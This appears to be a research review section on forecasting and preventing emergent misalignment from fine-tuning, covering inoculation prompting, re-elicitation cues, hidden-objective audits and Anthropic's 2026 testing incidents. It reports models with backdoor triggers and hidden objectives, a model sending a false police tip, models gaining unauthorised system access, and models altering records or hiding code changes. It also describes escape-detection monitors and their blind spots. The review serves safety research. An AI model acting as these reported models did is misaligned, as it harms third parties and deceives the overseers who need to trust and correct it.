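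*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has since tested how well language models, rather than people, can predict the effects of fine-tuning. Each question names a model, a set of training examples and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will clearly increase that failure. There are more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. The final test used only the five most capable models and datasets that had not been used to build the forecasters. The failure increased in about 22% of these cases.

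Leading language models did little better than guessing when asked directly, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models predicting their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance. Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that divides the problem into parts. One language model reads a sample of the training examples and reports any harmful patterns, and another scores how strongly these push towards each type of failure. A simple formula combines the results:

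$$\text{logit}(\hat p) = w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3B + w_4b$$

p̂ is the predicted probability of an increase, and the weights w come from earlier fine-tuning runs. α is how often this type of failure increased in those runs, γ is how strongly the new data push towards it, B is the strongest push towards any of the 16 failures, and b is how often the model fails this way before fine-tuning. The AUC was 0.801. When the researchers drew equal numbers of cases with and without an increase, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time.

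So prediction is possible to some extent, now that researchers have many earlier failures to learn from. The formula relied almost entirely on B, which suggests that the data's general tendency to encourage misbehaviour matters more than their match to a particular failure. That is encouraging for predicting failures nobody has listed, but Chen and colleagues tested only the 16 types on their list. They suggest leaving some types out of the forecaster's training to see whether it still predicts a problem. They also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

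They then used the forecaster to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. All the examples had passed OpenAI's content filter. On multiple-choice questions, misalignment usually increased less in models trained on the remaining examples than in those trained on the full set. Removing the same number of examples at random sometimes worked as well. In longer simulated conversations, the benefit of filtering with the forecaster was too small to be sure of. Balcells Obeso and colleagues likewise showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still produce misalignment.

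### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues proposed *inoculation prompting*, a remedy that keeps the training examples but adds to each one an instruction asking for the unwanted trait. Developers then use the model without the instruction. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction during training, the model learned both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to answer in English but still often used capitals.

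In terms of the calculation above, the instruction explains the Spanish, so the model can fit the examples without changing what it does when nobody asks for Spanish. Tan and colleagues similarly say that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" removed nearly all of the broad, emergent misalignment caused by fine-tuning on examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow habit in the data.

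The instruction has to describe the trait. For example, telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors had no effect. The description can leave out details, however. In another experiment, the training data contained a secret trigger that switched on the bad behaviour. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" worked without giving the trigger, while one that mentioned only evil was much less effective.

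Developers can therefore use the method with only a rough name for the trait, but they still have to suspect that training might produce it. For example, before 2025 nobody would have thought to tell a model to be evil while training it to like recorder solos.

An instruction may also name the trait well but fail to produce it. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that instructions work better if they bring out the trait strongly in the model before fine-tuning, so developers can try many instructions without training anything. But in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) the instructions often failed to bring out either bad advice or broader misalignment, perhaps because the model refused to follow them. The researchers tried ten rewordings and chose one that asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

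Naming a related trait can help. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea earlier in training. In models fine-tuned on risky advice, a version that covered several kinds of unsafe behaviour lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions about risky advice and from 0.41 to 0.17 on other questions. Versions aimed at rogue behaviour and misuse also gave some protection, although their data did not focus on risky advice. Ordinary inoculation prompting still did better than all of these versions on questions about risky advice.

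### Cues that bring the behaviour back

A model may pass the usual tests after such a remedy and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking the standard questions with and without a cue from the training data. For example, "How do I make a quick buck?" became "How do I make a quick buck in the maritime industry?" The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

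| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue | The cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions | Fish or the sea |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | A request to answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% | A request to answer as a Python string |
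| Insecure code that the user asked for | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% | A note about preparing a class |

The second row is the most worrying because real training data may contain a few bad examples among many good ones. Adding the good examples eliminated the misalignment on the standard test, but it remained when code was involved, much as in the invented calculation. The third row is more reassuring because the rate is low, at 0.41%. However, it qualifies an earlier finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that 200 harmless examples suppress the misalignment completely.

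The last row also changes how to interpret one of the original comparisons, in which asking for the insecure code had seemed to prevent misalignment. In GPT-4.1, the request had partly limited the misalignment to prompts about teaching. GPT-4o showed no clear effect of this kind.

Inoculation can create new cues. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for these answers all asked for the same unusual format. When the researchers used that format to ask the model its name, it said Hitler in 31% of responses. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of responses without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it. The rate also rose substantially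 with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt left fewer such cues, so the problem depends on the prompt's wording.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models. Unlike in these experiments, the model learns from answers it wrote itself, and its written reasoning is part of the training. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately and found that each usually reduced the problem without removing it. When the researchers repeated the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 was misaligned in 11.6% of responses after training on its own false answers to trivia questions, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

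To find leftover misalignment of this kind, a tester has to guess the cue. Someone who knows that the training data contained poisonous fish recipes can ask about fishing trips, but few people would think to test an instruction *not* to play unexpected characters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal activity in response to them is similar to its activity in response to the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a cue's strength better than similarity of wording did. A tester could use it to rank thousands of candidate prompts, but would still have to supply the candidates.

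In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked at a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning. From this, they could predict how well aligned the model's answer would be afterwards.

### Removing a concept during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, introduced in 2025, works on the model's internal features instead of its prompts. A person examines directions in those features, decides what each one represents, and marks the unwanted ones. Fine-tuning then runs with the marked directions removed, so the model can't rely on them to fit the examples. Fein and colleagues did something similar to reward models that had already been trained.

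The method requires less foresight than inoculation does. People only have to recognise a direction as harmful when they see what activates it, without having to predict that training on insecure code will lead a model to praise the Nazis. The ImageNet studies suggest that people can often judge a feature once a tool has found it.

Suitable directions seem to exist. Soligo et al. isolated one for general misalignment, and Evans describes work at OpenAI that found features associated with bad personas. But both groups were studying a failure they already knew about. Someone searching through features before anyone knew of emergent misalignment might have considered only those about code.

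Removing a direction also helps only if it is separate from what the model needs. The flattery direction in reward models was not separate, and a direction for malice might too carry information that a model needs to recognise a dangerous request.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Developers can also search a model for anything unwanted after training. In a *blind audit*, investigators study a model with a hidden objective without being told what that objective is. In 2025, Anthropic had teams of researchers attempt one on a model it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models.

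*AuditBench* (2026) automates this kind of exercise. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour was built in two ways, with two levels of training to make the model hide it. An AI agent questions each model, using whichever tools the researchers allow, and then states what it thinks the hidden behaviour is.

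The agent did best when it combined tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs with software that organises the search. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who seldom have access to a model's internal features. Simpler input-output methods failed on the recreated reward-bias model, but the behaviours and models were also different, so the tools may not be the only reason for the better result here.

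These audits are easier than a real search because the agent knows there is something to find, and the researchers know what it is, so they can tell when the agent has succeeded. A developer with a new model has neither advantage and must also decide when to stop looking. The 14 behaviours also came from a list that people wrote, so success shows that an agent can find a behaviour without being given its name, but not that it can recognise a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

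In 2026, Anthropic used an automated auditing tool more openly to look for failures in simulated workplaces. The cases it describes include a model that altered records, one that hid a code change, one that mislabelled a transcript and one that coached a person acting on its behalf. Anthropic says it aims to give developers concrete examples so that they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them, which in effect adds to the list of behaviours to check for in future.

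Sometimes nobody is looking for unexpected behaviour. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, to measure what their models could do without safeguards. Evans says that some of Anthropic's were mildly malicious themselves, as well as willing to help malicious users. The company had not intended this, and its staff had been using the models without realising they were malicious.

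### How the October 2026 incidents came to light

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was a police site about unsolved murders. The model wrote in the site's tip form that it might have information about a case. It left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

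Anthropic told the police about this on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Those 81 days include the time before Anthropic noticed and any time it spent investigating. Two days after telling the police, the company published a report on four categories of unintended action, some of them on federal, state and local government websites. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

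Anthropic already had several kinds of checks by then. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found an earlier group of incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic carried out the review after OpenAI disclosed incidents of its own, so it learned what to look for from another company's failure.

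Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published before the October report, describes two further checks. One is a real-time classifier. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The other is a set of automated monitors that search transcripts of past tests for escapes and for mistakes in how staff set up the environment.

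Both were sensible responses to the earlier incidents, but they focus on models going where they should not. Haiku was supposed to be on the web and could fill in a form without breaking any boundary, so a check for escapes would probably have flagged nothing. Probably nobody would have listed "false tips about murders" in advance, but someone might have foreseen the general problem, because the model was told to invent things to do on webpages and many webpages have forms.

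Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects real websites from these tests without anyone having to list what a model might do there. It doesn't protect them once customers connect a released model to the web, and Anthropic may learn less from tests without web access about how the model will behave on live websites.
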